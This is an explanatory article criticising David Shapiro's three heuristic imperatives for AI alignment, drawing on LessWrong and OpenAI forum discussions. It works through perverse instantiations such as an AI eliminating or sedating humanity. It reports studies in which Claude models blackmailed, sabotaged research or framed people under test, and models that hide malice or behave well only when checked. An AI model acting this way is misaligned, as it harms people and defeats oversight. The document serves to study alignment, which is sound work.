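# Criticism of David Shapiro's heuristic imperatives and alignment claims

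## What Shapiro proposed, and the first complaint that it was vague (2022 to early 2023)

The heuristic imperatives are three goals that David Shapiro proposed for advanced artificial intelligence: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. He offered them as a solution to the control problem, which is how to keep a machine more intelligent than people from harming them. Most researchers now speak of alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals match what people want. An AI built on the proposal would pursue all three goals in every task, whatever else its users asked of it. Critics have attacked the goals themselves. They have also attacked the idea that a model told to follow the goals would really hold them, and Shapiro's hope that competition among many AIs would keep the result safe.

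Shapiro worked as an IT infrastructure engineer before he became a YouTube commentator on AI. The author's note to his book *Benevolent by Design* (2022) credits him with more than ten years of independent study of deep learning, evolutionary algorithms and human cognition.

### What the goals cover

Shapiro had the three goals by July 2021, when he published *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*, a design for a system that would think in plain English, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. At the time, he called the goals core objective functions. The later wording gives each goal a very wide scope. The fullest statement is the GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives*, a page from the plan for worldwide alignment that Shapiro's community issued in May 2023.

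"Reduce suffering in the universe" covers pain and distress in all sentient beings, including humans, animals and other life forms. "Increase prosperity in the universe" covers well-being, flourishing and economic growth, again for all life forms. "Increase understanding in the universe" means that the AI itself, humans and other life should all learn more and share what they learn. An AI should pursue the three together and balance them roughly as a person balances various needs.

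Shapiro wanted three goals because he thought each would check the others, and he compared them to the legs of a stool. In the 2021 book he worried that a machine whose only goal was curiosity might vivisect animals, and that one whose only goal was to reduce suffering might conclude that the dead do not suffer. He reasoned that a machine that also had the goal of reducing suffering would leave the animals alone, and that one that also had the goal of increasing prosperity would need living things that could prosper.

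Including non-human life makes the three goals harder to interpret than they look. Economic growth has no obvious meaning for a wasp. When a farmer sprays a field against locusts, prosperity rises for people and falls for locusts, and the goals include no rule for weighing one against the other.

### The argument of *Benevolent by Design*

Barnes & Noble Press published the 170-page paperback on 26 February 2022. Its subtitle, *Six words to safeguard humanity*, matches the three goals, which are two words each.

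Shapiro posted the book's opening, which contains its main argument, on OpenAI's developer forum under the title *[BOOK] Benevolent By Design is NOW AVAILABLE*. Machines beat the best human at chess in the 1990s and have since overtaken people at one task after another, and Shapiro expects them to overtake people at everything. He considers such a machine almost inevitable because nations are racing each other to build it. He argues that people could not contain it for long, because any "digital leashes" would eventually fail. Engineers should therefore build a machine that wants to hold itself morally accountable, believes in its principles and would choose to keep them forever. He compares it to a dog that needs no leash. His argument excludes simple tools such as microwaves, because people don't want to debate ethics with them.

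Many people who worry about superintelligence would agree that attempts to control it will fail, but that does not show that anyone knows how to build an AI that needs no control. Shapiro had sketched a mechanism in 2021. The system would store memories of acting on the goals, those memories would become training data for its successors, and in time the system would come to identify with the goals. That is a prediction about training, and the book's opening argument gives no independent reason to believe it.

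The argument also makes the wording very important. Shapiro warns that humanity gets "only one shot". If people can neither contain the machine nor correct it later, most of the plan depends on six words, because whatever the machine believes at the start must be right.

### Five ways to describe what can go wrong

Later critics of Shapiro relied on a few ideas from alignment research. One is specification, also called outer alignment, which is the problem of stating a goal so that achieving it gives people what they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of companies, which society has told to maximise returns to shareholders. In his account, which the NZ Herald carried, the fossil fuel industry pursued this fixed target and won, while the environment, which the target left out, lost.

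Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the stated goal and not another goal it picked up in training. Suppose engineers train a program on mazes in which the exit always has a green door. The program may learn to look for green doors instead of the exit, and the engineers won't notice until it runs in a maze where a different door is green.

Perverse instantiation means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way its author would reject. The standard example for Shapiro's first goal is an AI that ends suffering by killing everyone who can suffer.

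Goodhart's law is that a measure of a goal tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises the measure. A hospital whose budget depends on a short waiting list can shorten the list by making it harder to join. Prosperity has this problem because any measure of it, such as national income, leaves things out.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. An AI might understand ethics thoroughly and not care about it, just as a good con artist understands a victim's feelings and uses that understanding to rob them. This possibility is a problem for a plan that depends on the AI believing in its principles.

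### From functions to heuristics

In a thread on the same forum called *What is a heuristic imperative?*, Shapiro wrote that he was "slowly pivoting" away from the term "core objective functions" because it was inaccurate and vague. He thought "heuristic imperatives" was more distinctive and more accurate.

The inaccuracy was real. In machine learning an objective function is a formula that gives every outcome a number, and the training process pushes that number as high or as low as it will go. Write S, P and U for the total amounts of suffering, prosperity and understanding. A literal objective function built from Shapiro's goals might be

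P + U − S

and a system that maximised it would look for whatever state of the world gave the highest total, however strange that state was. It would also need common units. Shapiro wrote in 2021 that the three goals carry equal weight, but equal weight means nothing until someone decides how much understanding makes up for a day of pain.

Shapiro thought of the goals as nudges in a direction, not quantities to maximise. A person who wants to build wealth does not raid Fort Knox, because that person has other goals, such as staying out of prison. In the 2021 book he had already called "objective function" a bit of a misnomer, because there is no optimal amount of suffering and the machine should not try to drive it to zero. He had also used the word "heuristic" early on. The README to *Core Objective Functions*, a project he hosted on GitHub under the name daveshap, describes the functions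 as "biomimetic and heuristic in nature" and refers to a model he trained in October 2021. The new name therefore matched what he had meant for some time and was not a concession to critics.

A rule of thumb that favours less suffering gives a machine no reason to seek the one extreme arrangement of the world in which suffering is lowest. That should reduce the problems of perverse instantiation and Goodhart's law, since both get worse the harder a system optimises. But it only helps if the system treats the goal as a rule of thumb, and calling it one doesn't guarantee that. Shapiro's own instructions are inconsistent on this point. In 2021 he wrote that, other things being equal, an AI facing two choices should take the one that reduces suffering more. A system that applies that rule to every choice is again minimising suffering wherever the other two goals do not conflict with this.

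Nudges also have the drawback that they rank very few outcomes, whereas a function to maximise is dangerous partly because it ranks them all. When two of the goals conflict, or when one goal favours two different people, a machine with only nudges has to decide on some other basis.

### The complaint on the OpenAI forum

One participant in the thread objected that Shapiro's terms were too vague. This person took "heuristic" to mean a pragmatic, somewhat makeshift principle to work with until a proper theory is found. On that reading, Shapiro was perhaps misusing the word. The participant also asked what suffering and prosperity are, and said that "understanding" might be clear enough, "or maybe not". They granted that Shapiro had "sort of" answered these points in advance, but objected that assuming the definitions will emerge in due course does not help the discussion. They also argued that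 every politician or pundit might agree to reduce suffering and increase prosperity "yet do nothing".

The complaint about the word "heuristic" is the weakest of these. Another comment in the thread described a heuristic, in the psychologist's sense, as a fast shortcut that usually gives good-enough results when time or computing power is short, and suggested the meaning could stretch to a default or fall-back. Engineers use the word more broadly still. Wirfs-Brock (2023), in *Expanding your Design Heuristic Repertoire One Experiment at a Time*, quotes the engineer Billy Vaughn Koen, who defines a heuristic as any plausible problem-solving aid that is "in the final analysis unjustified" and may fail. Shapiro's usage fits that definition well enough, though his README confuses matters by using "heuristic" to mean that the functions are learning algorithms, which is not the word's normal meaning.

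The definitions raise a different problem, which the complaint did not mention. Under all of them, a heuristic is fallible, and a sensible person drops it when it stops working. But the machine in *Benevolent by Design* is supposed to keep its principles forever, and "imperative" also implies a command it must obey. Shapiro never quite settles whether the machine should still follow a heuristic imperative when it gives a bad answer.

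The questions about suffering and prosperity are more serious. Shapiro had offered a reply of sorts in 2021, when he argued that suffering varies so much between people and organisms that no universal set of rules could capture it. He left prosperity open so that the AI could work out what it means for each individual. This deliberate vagueness is respectable (parents and constitutions do something similar), but it does not answer the remark about politicians. People can endorse a vague goal and still do opposite things, or nothing, so it does not yet guide action. OpenAI's *Our principles* is a more recent example. The company expects "universal prosperity" to remain very important, but in the same sentence it foresees periods when it will have to trade some goods off against others, and the word "prosperity" does not settle those trade-offs.

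### Does a better reader settle the matter?

Someone instead replied in the thread that the conversation had moved to "an entirely new paradigm" and that "ChatGPT4" had a far more nuanced understanding of these things than either party to the argument. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and advertised it as able to handle "much more nuanced instructions" than its predecessor (Fortune, 2023), so the reply was almost certainly written no earlier than that. Nothing in its wording identifies Shapiro as the author, so it should not be treated as his view, although he had written in 2021 that language models were already smarter than people gave them credit for.

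Whoever wrote it had a point. The demand for definitions rests on the idea that a programmer has to reduce "suffering" to something a computer can count. A language model does not need that, because it has learned how the word is used from an enormous amount of text, much as a child learns it from other people. Neither needs a definition to connect a burnt hand with suffering. Shapiro, in *[VIDEO] Implementing Core Objective Functions for safe, benevolent, and trustworthy AGI*, gave some small evidence of his own when he reported early success in training a model on examples of the goals. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn any intellectual task a person can.) One example in the project's README starts from someone who is confused about applying to college. Under "Reduce suffering", the response suggests that the person may lack a mentor or may be anxious, and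 recommends asking teachers and family for help. That is a sensible reading of a vague instruction, but it is an easy case, and Shapiro himself said that the dataset was limited and needed "a lot of help".

Hard cases are different. Suppose a dam would bring electricity and jobs to a city but flood villages whose people think of prosperity as staying on their grandparents' land. Both sides know what the word "prosperity" means, but they disagree about what a prosperous life is and who should give way. A stronger model would describe both views better, but even a perfect description would not settle which one to choose.

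GPT-4 also produced a version of this objection. In the discussion under *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pasted the proposal into GPT-4 to get a list of its problems. The output included warnings that cultures interpret prosperity and suffering differently, and that an AI following the goals might favour certain groups or ideologies. This is weak independent evidence, since the commenter observed that GPT-4 would explain the problems if a user asked for problems rather than reassurance. But this is also a reason for caution about the forum reply, because a model whose answer depends on how the question is phrased is poorly suited to decide whose prosperity counts.

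If the goals do not determine what to do, in practice the model's training data and the company that tuned it will. Russell's approach tries to avoid fixing the answer in advance. He argues that people cannot necessarily articulate their values, so a machine should have the single objective of realising human preferences and should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Faced with the dam, such a machine would at least have a reason to ask the villagers, though it would still have to weigh their preferences against the city's. Preferences may also be a bad guide. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point to humanity's moral record and suggest that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They add that it is not obvious what to align AI with instead.

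The best defence of the forum reply would treat this as a question of fact rather than a contest between conceptions. *Alignment to what*, another LessWrong essay, argues that human flourishing is a matter of fact. It says that health, social bonds, meaningful work and the capacity to direct one's own life are good for people because of human nature, and that biology, psychology and history can tell us more. If that is right, a very well-informed model could be a better judge of prosperity than the people arguing about it, as a doctor can be a better judge of a diet. That would probably settle some disputes that now look like clashes of values, but not obviously the one over the dam, where the city's people stand to gain work and the villagers to lose their social bonds, since the essay counts both as goods. Shapiro's goals also extend to every life form, and facts about what makes humans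 flourish don't determine how much human flourishing should give way to that of other life forms.

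## Would the three goals permit eliminating everyone? The LessWrong exchange of 2023

The question of whether the three goals require any people to be left alive came up in 2023 in the comments on a short LessWrong post, *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*. The post was by a reader of Shapiro's work who thought he "seems to have figured it out", recommended giving an AI the three goals before any others, and asked what problems could arise.

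The post's proposal amounts to a system prompt, which is text given to a language model before a conversation to direct its behaviour without changing the model itself. Shapiro also wanted to train models on the goals. Both versions use the same three goals, so an objection to their wording applies to both.

### The shortest objection

One commenter answered in two sentences: "AI is prosperous and all-knowing. No people, hence zero suffering."

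This is a perverse instantiation of all three goals at once, whereas the usual examples involve only one. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, imagines an AGI that pursues its goal of eradicating malaria by eradicating all mammals. Shapiro's prosperity goal would count against that plan, because killing the mammals would end their prosperity. The LessWrong commenter avoids this objection by having the AI itself prosper.

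According to the GATO Framework, which comes from Shapiro's community, the goals should lead to decisions that benefit "all life forms, including humans and machines", so a machine's prosperity seems to count. The same phrase is also the best textual defence against the objection, since killing people does not benefit them, and the page goes on to describe an ecosystem in which all can coexist. But this defence depends on what "all" means. The phrase forbids a machine-only world if "all" means everyone alive when the AI makes its decision, but permits one if it means everyone alive afterwards, because every life form left would be flourishing. No sensible reader would choose the second meaning, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

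Shapiro does not want this outcome. When he appeared on the Futurati Podcast episode *Could heuristic imperatives solve the AI alignment problem?*, the hosts wrote that he envisions AI contributing to a "post-scarcity, post-nihilistic future", which presumably includes people. The objection is that a machine could follow the wording of his goals without doing what he intended.

An agent that cared only about suffering might still have reasons to leave people alive. The Center for Reducing Suffering defends "minimalist" ethical views, on which the aim is to reduce what is bad and no separate good can make up for it. It denies that such views give anyone an automatic reason to seek an empty world, and it adds practical reasons against trying to create one. Minimalists can gain by cooperating with people who hold other values. They also don't know how common life is in the reachable universe,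 or whether a civilisation from Earth would cause more suffering with its resources than another would.

Those are good reasons for humans, but they are much weaker for the AI in the comment. An AI able to eliminate everyone has little to gain from compromising with them. It would also survive, so it could use the resources itself instead of leaving the universe to strangers.

### What GPT-4 listed

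The commenter who pasted the post into GPT-4 got a longer and milder list. Besides the warnings about culture and bias, it included conflicts between the goals, the difficulty of measuring progress and dividing limited resources, and the risk that people would manipulate the system for their own ends. It also included values that an AI with only these three goals might overlook, such as autonomy, privacy and fairness.

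The list does not include extinction. Its closest item is that an AI might reduce suffering "by suppressing information or emotions". Suppressing information would conflict with Shapiro's third goal because it reduces understanding, but suppressing emotions does not clearly conflict with any of the three. Emotionally numb people could still own good houses and make progress in physics. They would lose something closer to autonomy, which none of the goals mentions.

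The commenter thought Shapiro's heuristics were not obviously bad but were "thoroughly insufficient". They seemed to the commenter a reasonable starting point for present-day AI and good candidates for a constitutional AI, a model trained to follow a written set of principles. The commenter also linked to LessWrong's page on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. This idea supplies a motive that the two-sentence objection leaves out. A machine set on understanding the universe could use a great deal of electricity and computing hardware, and people occupy land and consume power. It could remove them to free up both, without any hostility.

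### The defence that the goals restrain one another

Shapiro answers that such objections consider the goals one at a time, or treat them as mathematics when he means for a language model to interpret them. In his view, an action that serves one goal but wrecks another is a failure.

Scheibling and Rostcheck develop this defence in an unfinished essay on aligning humans and AI. Their ideal is a society in which every participant, human or machine, is a subject and not an object, and they consider Shapiro's proposal the best alignment system currently known. They like its general wording because a model that has to reduce "suffering" must take into account what an action would do to everyone it affects, and the answer can change as people's needs change. They also prefer "increase" to "maximize" because it avoids the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine programmed to make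 as many paperclips as possible that sacrifices everything else to do it. Above all, they value the tension between the goals, which they expect to make a model compare solutions and abandon any that serves one goal at the expense of the others.

GPT-4's output described the same tension as a problem, giving the example that raising prosperity might require exploiting natural resources, which could damage the environment and increase suffering. Scheibling and Rostcheck are right that tension would eliminate many lopsided plans. But most useful plans set back at least one goal. A new railway makes a region richer, but building it will probably injure some workers. A model that abandoned every plan that set back any goal would never build the railway, or much else. To accept some of these plans, it needs a rule for how large a setback is acceptable, and tension alone doesn't provide one.

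The word "increase" also offers less protection than it seems to, because a machine that does not maximise anything can still bring about an extreme world. If machines count towards the goals, the world in the LessWrong comment has more prosperity, more understanding and less suffering than today's, so it improves on all three goals in the relative terms that Scheibling and Rostcheck recommend.

They are themselves wary of alignment by written rules. They cite Isaac Asimov, whose stories show three sensible laws of robotics leading to unforeseen conflicts, and they expect static rules to fail as AI develops. Shapiro's three goals avoid that criticism only if the machine treats them as principles whose purpose it understands, rather than as three more laws.

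### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see how much work the balance between the goals can do. The example is invented, and so are all its numbers. Suppose a machine gives every possible future a score and steers towards the highest:

score = prosperity + understanding − suffering

If today's world has 10 units of prosperity, 10 of understanding and 8 of suffering, it scores 10 + 10 − 8 = 12. A world of machines alone, with 12 units of prosperity, 20 of understanding and no suffering, scores 12 + 20 − 0 = 32. If only human prosperity counts, the machine world scores 0 + 20 − 0 = 20. That is still higher than today's score, so a machine maximizing the score would choose the world without people.

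The machine-only world wins this comparison because Shapiro gave the goals equal weight. Suppose instead that the machine multiplies human prosperity by a weight w. Today's world then scores 10w + 10 − 8, or 10w + 2, and the machine-only world still scores 20. Today's world scores higher only if w is more than 1.8, a number that nobody could get from the six words that state the goals.

A fairer test of the balancing argument doesn't let a gain on one goal offset a loss on another. The machine must reject any future in which any goal does worse than today, so prosperity must be at least 10, understanding at least 10 and suffering no more than 8. This is close to what Scheibling and Rostcheck describe. If only human prosperity counts, the test rules out the machine-only world, which has none, however much the machine would learn there. If machine prosperity counts, that world passes with a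 prosperity of 12.

Suppose the machines keep everyone alive, sedated and very rich. Material wealth rises to 15, the machines' research raises understanding to 20, and nobody suffers. The score is 15 + 20 − 0 = 35. This future passes every test and scores higher than all the others, even though only human prosperity counts.

A smaller population can also pass. Suppose a tenth as many people remain, each ten times as rich as now and suffering as much as the average person does today. Total prosperity is still 10 and total suffering falls to 0.8, so with the machines' research the score is 10 + 20 − 0.8 = 29.2. Nine in ten people are gone, but no goal is met less well than before, because the limits apply to totals rather than to individuals.

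| Future | Prosperity | Understanding | Suffering | Score | No goal worse than today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 | 8 | 12 | – |
| Machines only, machine prosperity counts | 12 | 20 | 0 | 32 | Yes |
| Machines only, only human prosperity counts | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | No |
| Sedated, rich population | 15 | 20 | 0 | 35 | Yes |
| One tenth of the people, each ten times as rich | 10 | 20 | 0.8 | 29.2 | Yes |

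The sedated world is an example of Goodhart's law. Wealth is ordinarily a decent measure of how well people are doing, because someone who owns more can usually do more of what matters to them. That link depends partly on people being awake to use what they own. Nothing makes a machine that searches all possible futures for the greatest wealth preserve that link, and in some of the highest-scoring futures, people are sedated and can't use what they own.

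One could repair the example by counting only human understanding, since sedated people learn nothing. This would help, but the machine would then move on to the next-best future, perhaps one in which people are awake, well taught in physics and medicated just enough that they never object to anything. Each repair rules out only a future that somebody thought of in advance. If the machine keeps its first principles forever, as Shapiro hopes in *Benevolent by Design*, a single overlooked future could ruin the plan.

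### A machine that keeps no score

These calculations all assume a system that maximises a score, and Shapiro rejects that assumption. A language model that interprets "prosperity" roughly as people do would be unlikely to classify a sedated population as prosperous.

Shapiro has some academic support for avoiding the formula. Peter Eckersley, of the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that an AGI should not have a utility function, a rule that assigns a single value to each outcome. Such rules cause problems when a system has several independent objectives that it cannot reduce to one another, and Shapiro's three fit that description. Eckersley also draws on impossibility theorems from ethics, which appear to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can respect all our strong moral intuitions. Maximising total well-being, for instance,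 can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, while maximising average well-being can favour getting rid of unhappy people.

This helps Shapiro against anyone who demands a precise formula, since perhaps nobody could supply an acceptable one. But a machine that reasons in English still has to choose between a larger population and a happier one, and if our intuitions about such cases clash, its choice will also violate some of them.

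Shapiro's answer succeeds only if the machine's way of choosing is moderate, as well as the wording of its goals. Consider an agent that drafts many plans and asks a language model which of them best fits the three goals. It uses no formula, but it still picks the top-ranked plan. That is probably harmless with ten plans, but with ten million the winner is much more likely to be a strange plan that the model has misjudged, because the search has had so many chances to find one. An agent that stopped at the first decent plan and avoided drastic, irreversible ones would be safer. Shapiro's talk of nudges suggests that he wants something like this, but "reduce suffering" does not specify when a machine should stop searching.

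Training can also reintroduce a score. Shapiro has proposed reinforcement learning on feedback about the three goals, and reinforcement learning trains a system to increase a reward. Tests could have a similar effect. *Heuristic Imperatives Assessment Framework*, by the GitHub user jormeijer, offers a way to measure how well an AI system adheres to the goals. The test is helpful as a measurement, but if a company used the results to choose which models to keep, it would be selecting for whatever impresses the assessor, and Goodhart's law would apply to the test as it did to wealth.

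The machine must also interpret the goals sensibly in situations no one has described to it. Suppose it does, and it rejects the sedated world because it recognizes that such a life is not prosperity. Then its broad understanding of what people care about has saved them, and the three goals have only pointed to that understanding. Shapiro could happily accept that. But a model that understood human values this well, and was reliably disposed to act on them, would probably refuse to sedate everyone even if its only instruction were to be good. The balance between the three goals would then matter much less than Shapiro, Scheibling and Rostcheck suppose.

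The wording might still be worth improving. *What Even Is This Timeline* discusses the document in which Anthropic describes the personality it wants its AI to have. The essay expresses doubt that writing such documents is relevant to the kind of alignment that matters in the long run, but says that since people are writing one, they should get it right. Applied to Shapiro, that advice suggests adding something the three goals leave out, a requirement that people consent to any drastic change in their lives. This would block the sedated world and the depopulated one more directly than a balance among totals does, although a sufficiently persuasive machine might get people to consent to either.

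## Would a model told to follow the goals hold them? The objection and the evidence since 2023

Better wording of the goals protects people only if the model acts on them. A language model that is given Shapiro's goals in its system prompt, or trained on them, may explain them well without acting on them.

### Prompting and training

The prompt that the LessWrong post recommended does not change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its responses. Deleting the prompt removes the goals, and even if the prompt stays, a clever later message may override it. IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* likewise says that system prompts can guide a model but are not a permanent part of it, and that users can often get around them.

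Training changes a model's weights, so its effects carry over into every conversation. But trainers can reward only behaviour they can observe. Suppose one model gives kind answers because it cares about suffering, and another because kind answers earn a high score. If both give the same answers throughout training, they earn the same scores, so scoring doesn't favour the first model over the second. The two may behave differently later, in a situation where a cruel answer would score higher. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to promote human flourishing, much as Shapiro does. In *Positive Alignment*, they list this inner alignment problem among the challenges for methods that learn from human preferences.

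Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification, a developer's written account of how its model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models that received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. Good behaviour can therefore reveal little about a model's values, and training on examples alone may not instil the intended ones. The result gives some support to Shapiro's idea that written principles can shape a model, since the difference in values came from the documents.

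### Three doubts from LessWrong

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter who had watched one of Shapiro's videos credited him with knowing many of the field's key ideas, including the orthogonality thesis. The commenter found some hope in language models' grasp of ethics but objected that understanding ethics is not the same as caring about it.

The objection establishes only that a model can understand a goal without holding it, but language models sometimes do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The model had the same knowledge of right and wrong under either name, so a lack of understanding cannot explain the difference.

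The second doubt comes from the discussion under *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*. The commenter who called the goals a reasonable start for present-day AI, and good candidates for a written constitution, also raised the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a model go badly wrong although a person might see nothing odd about them. Because of these, the commenter doubted whether "even an entirely correct english description of human values" would currently produce acceptable behaviour in every edge case. This objection goes deeper than the complaints about vague wording, because no rewording can answer it. It is consistent with calling the goals a reasonable start for present-day AI, because a company can patch a chatbot that fails on one strange input in a million, whereas Shapiro's argument in *Benevolent by Design* allows for only one attempt.

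Another comment in that discussion contrasted robust, security-minded alignment with "tweaking smaller language models" until their output "looks" correct. The commenter had looked over some of Shapiro's public work and thought he was very optimistic about how easy these problems are. A security engineer assumes that someone will search for an input that breaks the system, so good answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence that the system is robust.

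### What Shapiro's own experiment could show

Shapiro did fine-tune a smaller language model in October 2021. It was Curie, the second largest of the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered. According to the README he published as daveshap, each training input is a piece of text, such as a Reddit post or a medical note, followed by the name of one of the three goals. Each output describes the situation in terms of that goal, speculates about its causes and suggests what to do.

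The README contains no test results. Shapiro's announcement, *[VIDEO] Implementing Core Objective Functions for safe, benevolent, and trustworthy AGI*, includes a demonstration and the prediction that the functions will "intrinsically disagree with destructive desires", such as acquiring weapons. A demonstration of this kind can show that a small model has learned to write relevant advice in a set format, but not that it holds the goals, because the input names the goal every time. Almost anyone could suggest a way to reduce the suffering in a story, whether or not they would do anything about it themselves. A harder test would be to give the model some other task, without mentioning suffering, and see whether it accepts a worse result to avoid causing suffering.

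Shapiro's intended use of the fine-tuned model also weakens the link with training. He proposed feeding its output into a chatbot's "internal thoughts" to push the chatbot towards prosocial decisions. The chatbot's own weights would not change. The fine-tuned model would in effect write it a new prompt for each situation, and the chatbot could fail to follow that prompt, as it could any other.

In *Alignment Research*, Shapiro later compared two language models and asked which one "understands AGI alignment better". The models discussed what might go wrong if an AI pursued goals such as minimising suffering or maximising GDP. The comparison is useful, but it tests only understanding, which the first commenter was prepared to grant.

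### Reinforcement learning with heuristic imperatives

By 2023 Shapiro had a more ambitious proposal, reinforcement learning with heuristic imperatives. It adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes that method in three steps:

1. People write responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
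2. The model produces several responses to the same prompt and a person ranks them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict such rankings.
3. The first model produces more responses and adjusts its weights to raise the score that the reward model gives them.

Shapiro's version mainly changes the second step, so that human raters' preferences would no longer decide the score. Developers would train one model to judge whether a response fits the three goals and another to pick the better of two responses. They would test the resulting models on established prompts, then use the judges to label new examples automatically, train new models on those examples, and repeat.

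In a May 2023 video, which the blog post *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI* (2023) quotes at length, Shapiro argues that human feedback aligns a model with what people want, which often differs greatly from what they need. His method, he says, would instead align it with "what all life needs". Human feedback does have this weakness. A patient with a cold may prefer a doctor who prescribes useless antibiotics to one who prescribes rest, and a model trained on such preferences will learn to prescribe antibiotics.

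But the third step still trains the model to earn a high score from the judge, and the model can learn to do that without adopting the goals the judge is meant to protect. Shapiro's change therefore affects specification but not inner alignment. Automatic labelling also adds a risk. If the first judges score a soothing tone as a reduction in suffering, the next model learns to soothe, and later models learn from labels that repeat the error.

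In the video, Shapiro lists inner alignment among the problems his community was working on, along with dataset curation, and he names mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own. According to the GATO Framework, varied open-source training data helps prevent this. The aim is what the framework calls axiomatic alignment, in which a model has "a deeply entrenched comprehension and adherence" to the three goals and treats them as fundamental truths when it makes decisions.

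Training on varied examples helps with some failures. A program that has learned to look for green doors will stop doing so if enough of its training mazes have red ones. Variety helps less with a model that behaves well because it expects someone to check, since someone checks every training example. The framework also claims more than its argument supports. It first describes axiomatically aligned models as "less likely to deviate" from the goals, but a few lines later says axiomatic alignment "ensures" that they remain stable and ethical.

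The plan for the training method adds a second safeguard by using a group of models with different roles, so that one model with a hidden goal can't mislead the whole system. How much this helps depends on whether the models fail independently. If four models check each plan, each misses one harmful plan in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all four will miss the same harmful plan once in 10,000. If they share a blind spot, all four may miss it one time in ten. Models trained on the same data from the same judges are likely to share quite a few blind spots.

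### How to measure adherence

Anyone who trained such a model would need to test whether the training had worked. In the Heuristic Imperatives Assessment Framework, jormeijer proposes scoring a model's responses to scenarios that require a decision. Each scenario comes with an explanation of the ethical challenge and a list of weighted criteria. The template weights recognising harm at 0.9 under the suffering goal and evaluating impact at 0.7 under the prosperity goal. Comparing the scores should show whether a model neglects one goal in favour of another. The scenarios are in a public repository, where anyone can see and dispute changes.

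The weights specify how to trade the three goals off against each other, which the goals themselves do not. But the scenario's writer chooses the weights, so a high score partly measures agreement with that person. A model with no concern for anyone can also score well on a criterion such as recognising harm, simply by mentioning harm. The repository describes a method and lists future work, but contains no scores for any model. Another community project, *gato-toolkit*, generates scenarios and prompts a model to choose which of several actions best fits the goals. Its developers label it unstable and experimental, and it too relies on a model's stated judgement.

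*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a test that is harder to pass by saying the right things. The model answers 678 questions on a 35-article constitution without seeing the constitution during the test. Each question gives a realistic scenario and four possible actions. One action follows a particular article, while the other three violate it but come with a plausible ethical justification, so guessing scores 25%. The designers removed surface clues, such as the right answer being the longest, which made the test much harder, particularly for smaller models. This roughly fits the comment about tweaking small models. Even so, choosing an action from a list is easier than taking it when that means giving something up.

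### Models trained on written principles

Since 2025, researchers have much more thoroughly tested models trained on written principles. None of these studies used Shapiro's three goals, but several are relevant to his hope that a model can learn principles from text and keep to them.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) to take on 11 different characters. For each character, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions with these statements in its prompt, and they trained the small model to favor those answers over its own. The small model then generated 12,000 reflections and conversations in character, and they trained it on those too. Two characters come fairly close to Shapiro's goals. One puts humanity's flourishing above everything else, and the other has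 a deep love for all living beings.

The trained characters held up better than characters set by system prompts when users tried to break them. This supports Shapiro's view that principles should go into the training. But the same method produced a saboteur character that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The models' knowledge of ethics did not stop them from learning that role, as the orthogonality objection predicts.

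Kutasov and colleagues ran higher-stakes tests that tempt Claude to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists very similar temptations, but its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which an AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well and improved behaviour more on a broader assessment.

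Those results favour some of Shapiro's choices. His 2021 examples explained what was wrong in a situation as well as what to do about it, and explanation turned out to matter. His plan to let models produce training data also now looks more reasonable. In the advice experiment, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and the misbehaviour rate was about 1% with that step and 19% without it. More varied training environments also helped, as the GATO Framework had predicted, though the effect was small.

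The evidence gives less support to the hope of axiomatic alignment. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This is a large improvement, and in related experiments the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. But the principles are not functioning as axioms if the model still blackmails someone in nearly one case in five. Combining methods brought the measured rate to zero in Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers say they cannot rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action on its own. They also found that training on close copies of a test can produce an excellent score while improving behaviour elsewhere much less, which supports the worry about output that only looks correct.

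Models can also break their rules under pressure. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested eight models on 397 rules from published documents, including the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for their own models. They tested each rule with four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to make the model break the rule. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that apply to it in OpenAI's specification. Two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of theirs.

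The gap between the companies is less informative than it looks because the two documents differ in difficulty and a Claude model acted as the judge. Two judges from other companies ranked the models in the same order, but a single model's overall compliance score varied by as much as 0.22, on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the judge. After allowing for difficulty, Rhodes and Singer could not establish that models follow their own maker's document better than other models do. A company can therefore publish principles and try to train a model on them without getting a model that reliably follows them.

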